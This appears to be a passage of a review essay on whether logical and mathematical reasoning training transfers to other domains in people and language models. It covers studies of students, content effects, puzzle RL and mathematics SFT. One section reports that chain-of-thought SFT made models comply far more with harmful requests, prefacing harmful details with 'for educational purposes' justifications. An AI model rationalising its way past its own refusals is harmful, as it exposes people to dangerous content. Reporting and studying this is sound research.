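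School mathematics is a closer parallel to training a model on mathematics, because it seldom teaches logic explicitly. Attridge and Inglis recruited 124 students in England, aged about 16, and tested them near the start of the school year and again at the end. They analysed results from the 44 mathematics students and 38 literature students who took both tests. The mathematics course contained no lessons on conditional statements, and only one of the 929 questions in its recent exams included an explicit "if … then" sentence.

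The test had 32 problems about arbitrary letters and numbers, eight for each of four types of inference. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the mathematics students' acceptance of each type changed. The literature students did not change significantly on any of them.

| Inference | Example, given "if there is a T, there is a 7" | Valid? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | There is a T, so there is a 7 | Yes | +0.41 |
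| Modus tollens | There is no 7, so there is no T | Yes | −0.45 |
| Denying the antecedent | There is no T, so there is no 7 | No | −0.61 |
| Affirming the consequent | There is a 7, so there is a T | No | −0.47 |

Mathematics students became better at rejecting both fallacies but less willing to accept modus tollens, which is valid. Overall, their answers moved 0.49 standard deviations closer to textbook logic and 0.88 closer to a pattern in which "if T, then 7" has no bearing on a card unless the card is known to have a T. Attridge and Inglis suggest that school algebra teaches this habit. To solve an equation, students assume that it holds and work forward to what follows. They rarely have to work backwards from a false consequence until they meet proof by contradiction.

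Students who choose mathematics may differ from others in ways that affect how they develop. The mathematics group began with higher intelligence test scores, but the main results held after Attridge and Inglis adjusted for this. Changes in intelligence scores over the year did not explain the changes in reasoning either. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, which compares people from students to professors, cites a second study that found the same decline in modus tollens among English mathematics students.

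The mixed result matters more to the non-separability argument than the average gain. Studying mathematics changed how students reasoned about something other than mathematics, which counts against the view that skills never transfer beyond the subject where people learn them. But students improved at some inferences and got worse at others. A single score for "reasoning", like the one in Proposition 2, would show the improvement but not the loss of a valid rule.

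Some psychologists conclude from studies like those of Thorndike and Woodworth that people cannot separate a reasoning skill from the context in which they learned it. The results of the statistics lessons are hard to reconcile with that view. Nisbett argues instead that some abstract rules do transfer, especially when teachers combine the rule with examples and learners already have a rough version of it. On either view, we can infer very little from a rule's validity about how widely a person who has studied it will use it.

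### Content effects in language models

A *content effect* is a change in how well someone reasons when an argument's subject matter changes but its logical form does not. One example uses this syllogism: "All mammals can fly. All whales are mammals. Therefore, all whales can fly." The conclusion is absurd, but the argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Someone who calls it invalid because whales cannot fly has judged whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows from the premises. The opposite mistake is to accept "All roses need water. All flowers need water. Therefore, all roses are flowers" as valid. Both premises and the conclusion are true, but the conclusion does not follow.

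In 2024, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues reported in *Language models show humanlike content effects on reasoning tasks* that the content of a problem affects language models' reasoning much as it affects people's. Models have improved a great deal since then, and later work has looked for the cause of these effects and ways to remove them.

Some of this work examines activity inside the models. The activity in one layer is a long list of numbers, and researchers can look for one direction in those numbers that separates valid arguments from invalid ones and another that separates plausible statements from implausible ones. If the two directions are similar, the model represents an implausible conclusion somewhat like an invalid argument. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* compared the directions across combinations of models and prompts and found that content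 effects tended to be larger when the directions were more similar (p = 0.017).

This is a correlation, so something else about the models could cause both. Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing a model's internal activity while it reasons, a technique called *activation steering*. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) applied it to Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Simple classifiers detected both validity and plausibility best from activity in the third quarter of the layers. Shifting the activity by a fixed amount did not help every model. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that did not respond to a fixed shift, adjusting the shift for each argument raised accuracy and reduced the content effect.

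That result suggests that the model made poor use of information it already had. If so, content effects are partly an elicitation problem, and a developer could reduce them without teaching the model any new logic. The evidence is not conclusive, because a method that chooses how to adjust the model for each argument may itself supply part of the answer.

SemEval-2026 Task 11 was a research competition on separating content from form. Systems judged whether syllogisms in several languages were valid, and they were scored on both their accuracy and the size of their content effects. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that reduces each argument to its abstract structure before judging it, which substantially lowered the content effect while keeping accuracy high. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that small models became less biased by content after training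 on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, which describes the system with the theorem prover, reports that Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, reasoned poorly about syllogisms without the prover and showed a high content effect.

Two of these systems remove the content before the argument is judged. This would help little if the models already responded only to form. The success of training on logical notation is more encouraging for Sahoo and colleagues, since it suggests that a model can learn to depend less on content.

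### Whether the gap closes in stronger models

Most of these measurements come from small models. The largest model in the steering experiments of *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* has 32 billion parameters, and results at that scale don't show how large content effects are in the leading reasoning models of 2026. A chain of thought might reduce these effects, because a model that writes out the form of an argument can check it directly. Increasing model size alone may not, since Kim and colleagues found signs of more interference from world knowledge in larger models.

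A shrinking gap would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a strong model judges 97% of believable syllogisms correctly and 95% of unbelievable ones, with 100 of each. The difference is two questions, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of almost three points. The UFAL-CUNI team similarly says the competition's ranking can penalize accurate systems too heavily for small differences in a small sample. A model that gets nearly every three-line syllogism right also has almost no room to show a content effect, even if it would show one on longer arguments. A fair comparison would use harder arguments as the models get better and, at each level of difficulty, vary only how believable the arguments are.

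Even a large content effect would not show that training fails to transfer. For example, mathematics training might raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 95% on believable arguments and from 70% to 75% on unbelievable ones. The model would still not apply its rules equally well to all content, but it would have improved on both kinds of argument. Measuring only the gap would miss this improvement, because the gap is 20 points both before and after training.

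## Training on logic puzzles and testing on other subjects

Logic puzzles contain almost no subject knowledge, so if a model practises only on puzzles and then improves in algebra, programming or medicine, something other than new knowledge must have carried over. This makes puzzle training the most direct test of whether logical reasoning transfers. None of the experiments below tested how models reason about themselves, though, so they provide only indirect evidence on that question.

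### One puzzle in full

In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people, Zoey and Oliver. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight." Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave."

Suppose Zoey is a knight. Then she is telling the truth, so Oliver is a knave and his statement must be false. But an "if and only if" statement is true when both halves are true or both are false. Here both are false, because Oliver is not a knight and Zoey is not a knave. A knave would then have told the truth, which is impossible, so Zoey is a knave. Her statement is false, which makes Oliver a knight, and his statement is true because both halves are true.

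To solve this puzzle, a model has to assume something, work out what follows, abandon the assumption if it leads to a contradiction, and check the final answer against every statement. It could use these habits in other subjects, as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction. But the puzzle contains no theorems about triangles, so a model that got better at geometry after solving thousands of such puzzles would have to be making better use of geometry it already knew.

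### From puzzles to mathematics and code

Xie and colleagues used RL to train the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight islanders rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, more than in any it had trained on, its accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

The model also improved on two American mathematics competitions, by 125% on the AIME and 38% on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be an increase of 125%.

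An earlier experiment trained models by imitation instead. For *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (2024), Morishita, Morio and colleagues wrote a program that generated 100,000 multi-step deductions about invented facts, such as "If a Foo star exists, a Bar star also exists." Because the facts were invented, a model could not answer from memory. They called the method Additional Logic Training and applied it to two Llama 3.1 models. The table shows average scores for the larger, 70-billion-parameter model. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of varied, difficult tasks.

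| Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Code | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| BBH, answering directly | 60.4 | 65.4 |
| BBH, with a chain of thought | 82.1 | 83.6 |

Scores on some benchmarks rose much more than these averages. One logic benchmark rose from 49.6 to 81.6 and one programming benchmark from 32.3 to 42.6. The largest gain in mathematics was 7.6 points, on school word problems. Scores barely changed on competition mathematics (23.7 to 24.4) and graduate-level science (40.7 to 40.6). Morishita and colleagues suggest that some science questions require knowledge the model lacks, which better reasoning cannot supply.

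The gains in finding explanations (abduction) were just as uneven. On a benchmark with artificial rules, the model's score rose from 84.0 to 95.7. On one about everyday events, where the model has to judge which explanation is more plausible, it went from 85.4 to 85.5.

The gains depended on an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) that kept the weights close to their original values. Without this constraint, the trained models did worse than models with no logic training, presumably because the invented facts in the training data displaced real ones learned earlier.

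Li and Webb's small networks needed either a large vocabulary or many patterns to learn a skill that still worked when the words changed. When Morishita and colleagues cut their training vocabulary from about 100,000 words to 100, their 8-billion-parameter model's logic average stayed at 52.2, but it fell to 50.4 when they cut the number of deduction rules from about 50 to two. A pretrained model has already seen words in many roles, which may be why varied rules mattered more than varied words.

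### Transfer between kinds of puzzle

*Reasoning Gym* is a library of more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used the library to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, by RL on one category of puzzle at a time. They then tested each trained model on some of the other categories. A dash in the table marks a combination they did not report.

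| Test category | Before | After logic training | After games training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8% | – | 45.6% |
| Cognition (patterns and spatial puzzles) | 11.6% | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Graphs (networks of linked points) | 19.8% | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| Algorithmic tasks | 13.5% | 16.4% | – |
| Geometry | 0.8% | – | 6.8% |
| Games | 8.4% | 7.6% | – |
| ARC (abstract visual patterns) | 6.5% | – | 4.3% |

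Logic training raised accuracy by 13.3 points on cognition tasks and 9.1 on graph tasks. The largest gain in the table, 21.8 points in algebra, came from training on games. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill in satisfying constraints carried over to algebra. However, in a separate experiment, games training raised the model's accuracy on an unfamiliar game only from zero to 3.3%. If the model gained so little skill at games, most of the gain in algebra probably came from something else, such as learning to lay out its work and finish its answers.

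The losses on games and ARC are small enough to be noise, but another experiment also gives reason to doubt that every kind of puzzle helps. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports that adding ARC puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and logic problems coincided with drops of 3.9 to 5.0 points on the AIME. One explanation it offers is that matching visual patterns interferes with step-by-step derivation. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a five-point drop is one or two problems.

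### Whether deduction, induction and abduction come apart

Sahoo and colleagues' formula treats deduction, induction and abduction as separate quantities that reinforce one another. In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on each type of reasoning alone, which makes it possible to see whether improving one improves the others.

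The deduction puzzles were long logical formulas, and the task was to find which variables must be true or false to make the whole formula true. The induction puzzles were number sequences such as 5, 10, 6, 12, 15, 30, 26, 52, 55, 110. (The pattern is to double, subtract 4, double and add 3, so the next number is 106.) The abduction puzzles used rules such as "if M or L, then B", and the task was to find which values of M and L would make B true.

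The training sets had 3,400 deduction questions, 4,300 induction questions and 8,800 abduction questions. A larger "teacher" model wrote up to five usable solutions to each question, and a smaller "student" model learned to imitate them. Cao and colleagues used two students (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B), two teachers and four ways of updating the student, which gave 16 trained models for each mode of reasoning. They tested these models on five benchmarks written in ordinary language. The table shows how many of the 16 scored higher than the same student did before training.

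| Benchmark | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (does a conclusion follow from the premises?) | 14 | 9 | 8 |
| αNLI (which explanation is most probable?) | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| RECV (is a claim true, given the evidence?) | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| WinoWhy (is this the right reason for an answer?) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| True Detective (who committed the crime?) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Deduction training helped most reliably on FOLIO, the benchmark closest to pure deduction. Induction and abduction training helped more often with explanations and claims. This is some evidence that the three modes of reasoning are partly separate, but the overlap is large, since training on any of them helped at least half of the models on FOLIO, αNLI and RECV. On the other two benchmarks, most models did not improve, whichever mode they were trained on.

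Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, followed by induction and then abduction, based on the highest average score that each mode achieved with solutions from the Llama teacher. This ranking is not consistent across models. The order is reversed for the Llama student with the Qwen teacher, where the best averages were 59.2 for abduction, 56.1 for induction and 54.8 for deduction. The deduction score is below the 55.4 that the student scored before training. Across all three modes, only 21 of the 48 trained models improved their average on the five benchmarks.

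Training on abduction also produced the largest single gain, raising the Llama student's WinoWhy score from 48.6 to 63.2, the 14.60-point increase reported in the paper's abstract. It also produced the highest True Detective score of any trained model, 47.8, up from 40.1.

On the artificial tasks, scores in the three modes diverged more. In one version of Qwen3-8B, induction training raised induction from 67.3% to 77.0% and deduction from 79.7% to 89.0%, while abduction fell from 35.3% to 11.0%. Anyone who claims that a gain in one mode must bring gains in the others would have to explain this drop. Forgetting is a likely explanation, because another version trained on the same data scored zero on abduction, which suggests that it had lost the ability to do the task at all rather than that it reasoned slightly worse.

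The three tasks also may not isolate three modes of reasoning. Each mode is represented by a single task, and the abduction task never requires the model to decide which explanation is most plausible, as a detective must. In preparing the training data, Cao and colleagues removed very short responses but did not check whether the remaining solutions were right. The Llama teacher solved only 16% of the abduction test questions, so most of its abduction solutions were probably wrong. Yet imitating them raised the Llama student's RECV score from 72.0 to 81.7, the highest of any trained student. The student probably learned something from these solutions other than how to do abduction correctly.

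A model can reach the expected answer through invalid reasoning. One FOLIO problem places a cove on an island in the South Shetland Islands and adds, wrongly, that Antarctica is on those islands. The task is to judge whether the cove is outside Antarctica. Before deduction training, the Qwen student relied on real geography and answered "true". After training, it answered "false", which Cao and colleagues count as a success because the model kept to the premises. But the premises only place both the cove and Antarctica in the South Shetlands, so the logically correct answer is "uncertain". The trained model reached "false" by reversing the premise and treating the islands as part of Antarctica.

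### Could the gains come from answer format?

Some of these gains may come only from learning where to put the answer, as in Lyu's experiments. A likely example is in *When Domains Interact* (2026), where RL on logic problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 8.1% to 21.5% on GPQA, a science benchmark whose questions normally have four options. Random guessing would give 25%, so the untrained model was probably failing to give answers the scorer could read, and much of the gain may come from fixing that.

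Cao and colleagues controlled for format best, by having a language model compare each response with the correct answer, so a right answer in the wrong place could still count. Stojanovski and colleagues left the training bonus for correct formatting out of their test scores, but a right answer could still be marked wrong if the scorer could not find it. Xie and colleagues rewarded a strict layout during training and had no comparable control for the mathematics tests.

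As a different kind of control, Morishita and colleagues trained the same Llama models in the same way on an older collection of logic problems, which had only two deduction rules and a vocabulary of at most 100 words. The larger model's average over all benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 60.4, compared with 64.4 after training on the new collection, so training on just any logic problems was not enough. Coding was an exception, because the older collection raised the coding average by 3.0 points, about half of the 6.2 points gained from the new one.

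Their BBH results suggest that format still mattered in some cases. With a chain of thought and no examples in the prompt, the larger model improved from 50.1 to 60.8. With three worked examples, it improved only from 82.1 to 83.6. The examples show a model how to answer, so some of the 10.7-point gain without them may come from learning how to answer. The model also had less room to improve with examples because its score was already high.

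*Scaling the Scaling Logic* held more of the training constant. It compared training on an existing set of puzzles with training on a set developed from it, using almost the same number of puzzles and the same number of training steps. Training on the new set led to a score 4.9 points higher on the 2025 AIME. If both sets taught the format equally well, the difference came from the puzzles themselves.

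### Could they come from longer answers?

As Xie and colleagues trained their model, its average response grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer responses could help with competition mathematics even if each step of reasoning were no better. To test this, they compared two models trained from the same starting point. One wrote shorter responses as it improved, while the other wrote longer ones without improving. This shows that longer responses alone are not enough to improve performance. But the two runs also differed in their settings and in the difficulty of their puzzles, and the comparison did not measure how much of the gain in mathematics came from length.

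Morishita and colleagues' model gained five points on BBH when it answered directly, without a chain of thought. This is the best evidence that longer chains of thought do not fully explain the gains from training.

In other cases, writing more seems to be a large part of the gain. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, only on grid puzzles. They first trained it to imitate puzzle solutions from a stronger reasoning model, which raised its accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 9.4% to 27.0%. RL on puzzles then added only 2.6 points. After the imitation stage, the model's responses to hard olympiad problems contained an average of 19.6 distinct stretches of reasoning, such as a calculation or a check, up from 2.8 before training. The average number of checks rose from 0.1 to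 4.0.

Practice on puzzles changed how the model worked on mathematics, so this is transfer. It may also be largely elicitation, meaning that training drew out abilities the model already had, since the puzzles taught it no new mathematics. Xie and colleagues' model likewise showed some reflection and checking by step 10 of 3,600, before it could have learned much from the puzzles.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that their training extended what the model could solve. After the full training, the model solved 36% of 100 hard olympiad problems at least once in 32 attempts, up from 16%, while its accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 1.5% to 3.2%. But making rare successes more frequent can also raise the share of problems solved at least once. If the chance of solving a problem goes from 1% to 2% per attempt, the chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts goes from 28% to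 48%.

### Could the base model have seen the tests?

Xie and colleagues tested the trained model on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and AMC problems from 2022 and 2023. These were public before the release of the model they started from, so its pretraining data may have included some of the problems and solutions. Puzzle training could not add to what the model had memorized, but the experiment does not rule out that the training helped the model use this material by making it work more carefully.

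*ReSyn* (2026) also reports gains in mathematics after training a Qwen model on synthetic puzzles, and it analyzes possible overlap between those puzzles and the mathematics tests. The analysis does not cover test problems the model may have seen in pretraining. Stojanovski and colleagues have a better safeguard because their programs generate new test problems. A model is unlikely to have memorized those exact problems, though it may have seen many similar ones.

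Pretraining can also affect how much a model gains from the same exercises. When Stojanovski and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on generated mathematics problems, the Qwen model gained 9.7 points on a standard mathematics benchmark and the Llama model gained 1.1, even though the Llama model trained for longer. It is therefore risky to generalize from Qwen models alone, and Xie and colleagues, *ReSyn* and the Reasoning Gym puzzle-transfer tests all used them. Puzzle training also transferred in Morishita and colleagues' Llama models and in OLMo, so the effect is not limited to Qwen, but its size may differ between models.

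## Three studies of mathematics-only training

Most training for reasoning uses mathematics and code rather than logic puzzles, so the side effects of training on those subjects matter more in practice. Three research groups have trained the same open model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone and tested it on other subjects. The first group concluded that RL transfers well and that SFT often damages other abilities. The second found that SFT also transfers well if it lasts long enough and the solutions it trains on are good. The third found that performance dropped in some cases under both methods, and that gains depended on the model and the test.

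### RL and SFT on the same problems

Huan and colleagues began with more than 20 reasoning models that other developers had already trained. The models had different starting points, so the researchers needed a common measure of how much of a gain in mathematics carried over. They sorted 12 benchmarks into mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams) and non-reasoning tasks such as following instructions. For each benchmark they took the relative gain, which is the change in score divided by the score before training. ΔR is the average relative gain in a group of benchmarks. The *Transferability Index* for other reasoning is then:

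TI_other = 100 × ΔR_other / ΔR_math

An index of 50 means the average relative gain outside mathematics was half the gain in mathematics. If mathematics scores rose, a negative index means the other scores fell on average. A second index measures the same ratio for non-reasoning tasks.

Huan and colleagues write in their abstract that most models that succeed in mathematics fail to transfer their gains. But in their detailed results, 14 of the 15 models have a positive transfer index for other reasoning. The losses were mainly in non-reasoning tasks, where all nine models trained with SFT have a negative index and five of the six trained with RL have a positive one.

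These models differed in much more than the training method, and some had also trained on other subjects. Huan and colleagues therefore ran the controlled experiment described earlier, using 47,000 mathematics problems. The larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions for SFT using a long chain of thought.

| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
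| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

The SFT model improved almost as much in science as the RL model did, but it got worse at coding and much worse at following instructions. Whether SFT appears to "transfer" therefore depends on which of these tests is used.

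### How much of the gain carried over

The RL model's index is easy to work out from its scores. In mathematics, its relative gains were 328% and 309% on two years of the AIME, 45% on MATH500 (a set of 500 varied problems) and 21% on olympiad problems, for an average of 176%. Outside mathematics, it gained 35% in science, 37% in coding, 7% on medical exams and 511% in planning, for an average of 148%. Dividing 148 by 176 gives an index of 84. Huan and colleagues report 79.6. (They also print 60.0% as the model's average score on these four benchmarks, but the four scores average 51.0%.)

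Most of that index comes from the planning benchmark, ACPBench. The base model scored 10.7% on it, which is less than random guessing would give even with nine options per question, so the model was probably failing to give answers the scoring program could read. Without ACPBench, the average gain outside mathematics falls to 26% and the index to 15.

For the SFT model, the same calculation gives an index of 86 with ACPBench, a planning benchmark, and about −0.5 without it. The published index is 68.6, which may be a copying error because it is also the model's ACPBench score. SFT and RL appear to transfer equally well if ACPBench is included, but only RL appears to transfer if it is left out.

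Dividing by the gain in mathematics also favours models that learned little mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without its long chain of thought. This model's AIME 2024 score rose only to 16.0% and its coding score fell to 23.5%, yet it has the highest index in the study, 741.5.

The RL model gained an average of 26.2 percentage points in mathematics and 9.5 points on the three non-mathematics reasoning benchmarks other than ACPBench. By this measure, a little over a third of the gain carried over.

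### Changes inside the models

To find out why SFT did more damage, Huan and colleagues ran the same questions through each model before and after training and recorded the activity in each layer. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which this activity varies most, to reduce it to two coordinates per layer. Averaging these coordinates over the layers gives one point for each version of the model, and the distance between the two points is the *PCA shift*.

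| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT, with long chains of thought | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT, without them | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

RL changed the model's internal representations least in every group, and the researchers conclude that this is how it preserves general abilities. The non-reasoning results fit this explanation poorly. On those tests, the representations of the RL model and the first SFT model changed almost equally, but the models averaged 53.2% and 21.1%. The other SFT model's representations changed about three times as much, yet it scored higher than the first SFT model, at 29.0%.

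Huan and colleagues also compared the models' choice of words, by counting the tokens in each trained model's response that the base model would have been less likely to choose. When the prompt asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the RL model's response contained 14 such tokens and the SFT model's contained 158, many of them words like "Wait", "Alternatively" and "check". The SFT model had learned to work through mathematics problems at length, and it treated the email in the same way. This kind of damage can lower a model's score without any loss of reasoning ability.

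RL may also have changed the model less because its learning rate, which scales the size of each weight adjustment, was one fiftieth of the rate for SFT.

### What happens when SFT lasts longer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some of the reported damage comes from stopping training too early. They trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems, again with correct solutions from Qwen3-32B. They went through the data eight times, rather than once or twice, and tested the model along the way. They repeated the whole run with different random seeds, and the table gives averages over three runs.

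| Benchmark | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (one pass) | Step 640 (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |

At step 20, mathematics training seems to have ruined the model's coding. After one pass, coding is slightly better than before training, but instruction following is still worse. After eight passes, every score in the table is above its starting point. Ren and colleagues call this pattern *dip and recovery*. It also appeared in IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, whose coding score fell from 7.8% to 0.2% before rising to 43.8%.

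Response length helps explain the dip. On science questions, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end of training. The model seems to have learned to write longer responses before it learned to use the extra length. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 derived an equation it could not solve, noticed this repeatedly, and ran out of space without trying anything simpler. The fully trained model also made a mistake on that problem, but it then tried a second method, saw that the results disagreed, and went back to the faulty step.

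Repeating the same solutions worked better than seeing more of them once. With training fixed at 640 steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave a science score of 59.9%, against 46.8% for a single pass through 20,000. When Ren and colleagues cut the learning rate to a fifth in a one-pass run, the model finished with lower scores on every test, including 34.4% in coding, which was below its starting score. Scores also fell across most subjects, including mathematics, when they trained for 16 passes at double the usual learning rate without gradually reducing it.

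### Same problems, different solutions

Ren and colleagues kept the problems the same and changed only the solutions the model imitated. The choice of solutions mattered as much as the length of training.

| Solutions imitated | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 44.1% | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Full chain of thought and write-up | 66.0% | 63.3% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
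| Write-up only | 17.0% | 48.3% | 40.3% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 38.4% | 20.4% | 52.8% |

(The paper gives the base model's GPQA-Diamond score as 44.1% here and 41.8% in its appendix.)

The human solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps. Training the model to imitate them did not improve its mathematics and nearly halved its coding score. All the training problems were mathematical, so their subject cannot alone determine how training affects other domains. The full chains of thought include false starts, checks and changes of approach that the write-ups leave out, and these seem to have helped most with coding and science. Training on the full chains was slightly worse than training on the write-ups for following instructions.

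Ren and colleagues tested this idea with Countdown, a game in which a player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides a few numbers to reach a target. To make 41 from 5, 6 and 7, a player might try 6 × 7 − 5, get 37, then go back and try 5 × 7 + 6, which gives 41. The mathematics is simple arithmetic, but the game takes a lot of trial, checking and backtracking.

Training the model solely to imitate 20,000 Countdown solutions raised its AIME 2024 score from 14.7% to 41.7%, a far larger gain than it made from write-ups of real mathematics problems. Its science score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its coding score from 37.5% to 43.8%, while its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 61.3%.

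As with the puzzle training in the previous section, the gain in science must come from better use of what the model already knew or from a better answer format. Format probably accounts for only part of the gain, because the mathematics write-ups also ended in a clearly marked answer, and training on them raised the science score only to 48.3%.

### Stronger models gain more

Training on the same game raised the MATH500 score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but initially weaker model, only from 53.7% to 54.5%. Ren and colleagues suggest that habits such as backtracking help only if the model has enough knowledge to apply them to.

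They found a similar pattern when they gave the full mathematics training to Qwen3 models of four sizes. The model with 14 billion parameters improved most, while the one with 1.7 billion got slightly worse at mathematics, coding and science. The smaller model's responses to AIME problems averaged almost 30,000 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768. It had learned to write as if it were checking its work without actually doing so. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space.

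This small model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 22.0% to 33.7%, so Ren and colleagues are too harsh in describing its results as marginal or negative on every benchmark.

Transfer also occurs from code. Training the 14-billion-parameter model on code solutions instead of mathematics led to the same dip and recovery, and raised its AIME 2024 score to 60.3%, close to the 66.0% from mathematics training.

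### SFT ahead of RL, and weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues also trained the base model with RL on the same mathematics problems, for the same number of updates as SFT. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks. It reached 55.1% in coding and 63.3% in science, compared with 44.0% and 51.2% for the better of two RL versions.

This reverses the ranking that Huan and colleagues found, but it does not show that SFT is the better method. The SFT model learned from a larger model's full solutions, while the RL model had only the answers. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, and the RL run was weak, raising the AIME 2024 score only from 14.7% to 19.7%. Ren and colleagues warn against a general conclusion and note that RL is sensitive to reward design.

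Longer SFT also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues gave the models 300 such requests and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judge the responses. The 14-billion-parameter model fully complied with 20.0% of the requests before training, 53.7% after SFT on full chains of thought, and 23.3% after SFT on the write-ups alone. Compliance also rose in the two other models they tested, one of them from a different developer.

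The mathematics problems and final solutions were the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the chains of thought. A model trained on them often began with a warning, justified continuing with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. A program that searched for such phrases found this pattern in 67.3% of the model's responses, up from 6.3% before training. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to work around any obstacle, including its own tendency to refuse.

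That would also be transfer, but of a disposition rather than of reasoning ability. The phrase counts support this explanation but don't prove it, because a model that complies more often also has more occasions to produce justifications. Whatever the cause, a developer who measured only coding and science would have missed the change.

### The same training on two different models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether these results depend on the model. (This is not the Cheng group whose cross-domain RL experiments came up earlier.) They applied RL to Qwen3-14B-Base and to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, using the mathematics problems that Huan and colleagues had assembled.

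| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4% | 35.3% | 30.5% | 30.8% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling other programs) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |
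| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0% | 63.5% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2% | 59.6% | 69.3% | 68.1% |

Of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, several of which are not in this table, Qwen improved on eight and Gemma on four. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of the 14.

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In a separate run with 1,024 attempts per science question, Gemma's average accuracy fell only from 39.0% to 38.6%, so the larger drop in the table is probably mostly chance. But in six of the eight opposite results, both models' scores changed by at least two points, and in planning, tool use and common sense about time, both changed by at least four.

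Gemma's mathematics hardly improved, so its losses are not evidence that better mathematics makes everything else worse. Its score rose by 2.0 points on MATH500 and 2.5 on AIME 2024, and fell slightly on a fourth mathematics benchmark. Google had also already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model came straight from pretraining. Part of Qwen's improvement may therefore be basic skill in answering questions, which Gemma already had. The same problems and method can have different side effects in different models, but the experiment does not establish which difference between the models is responsible.

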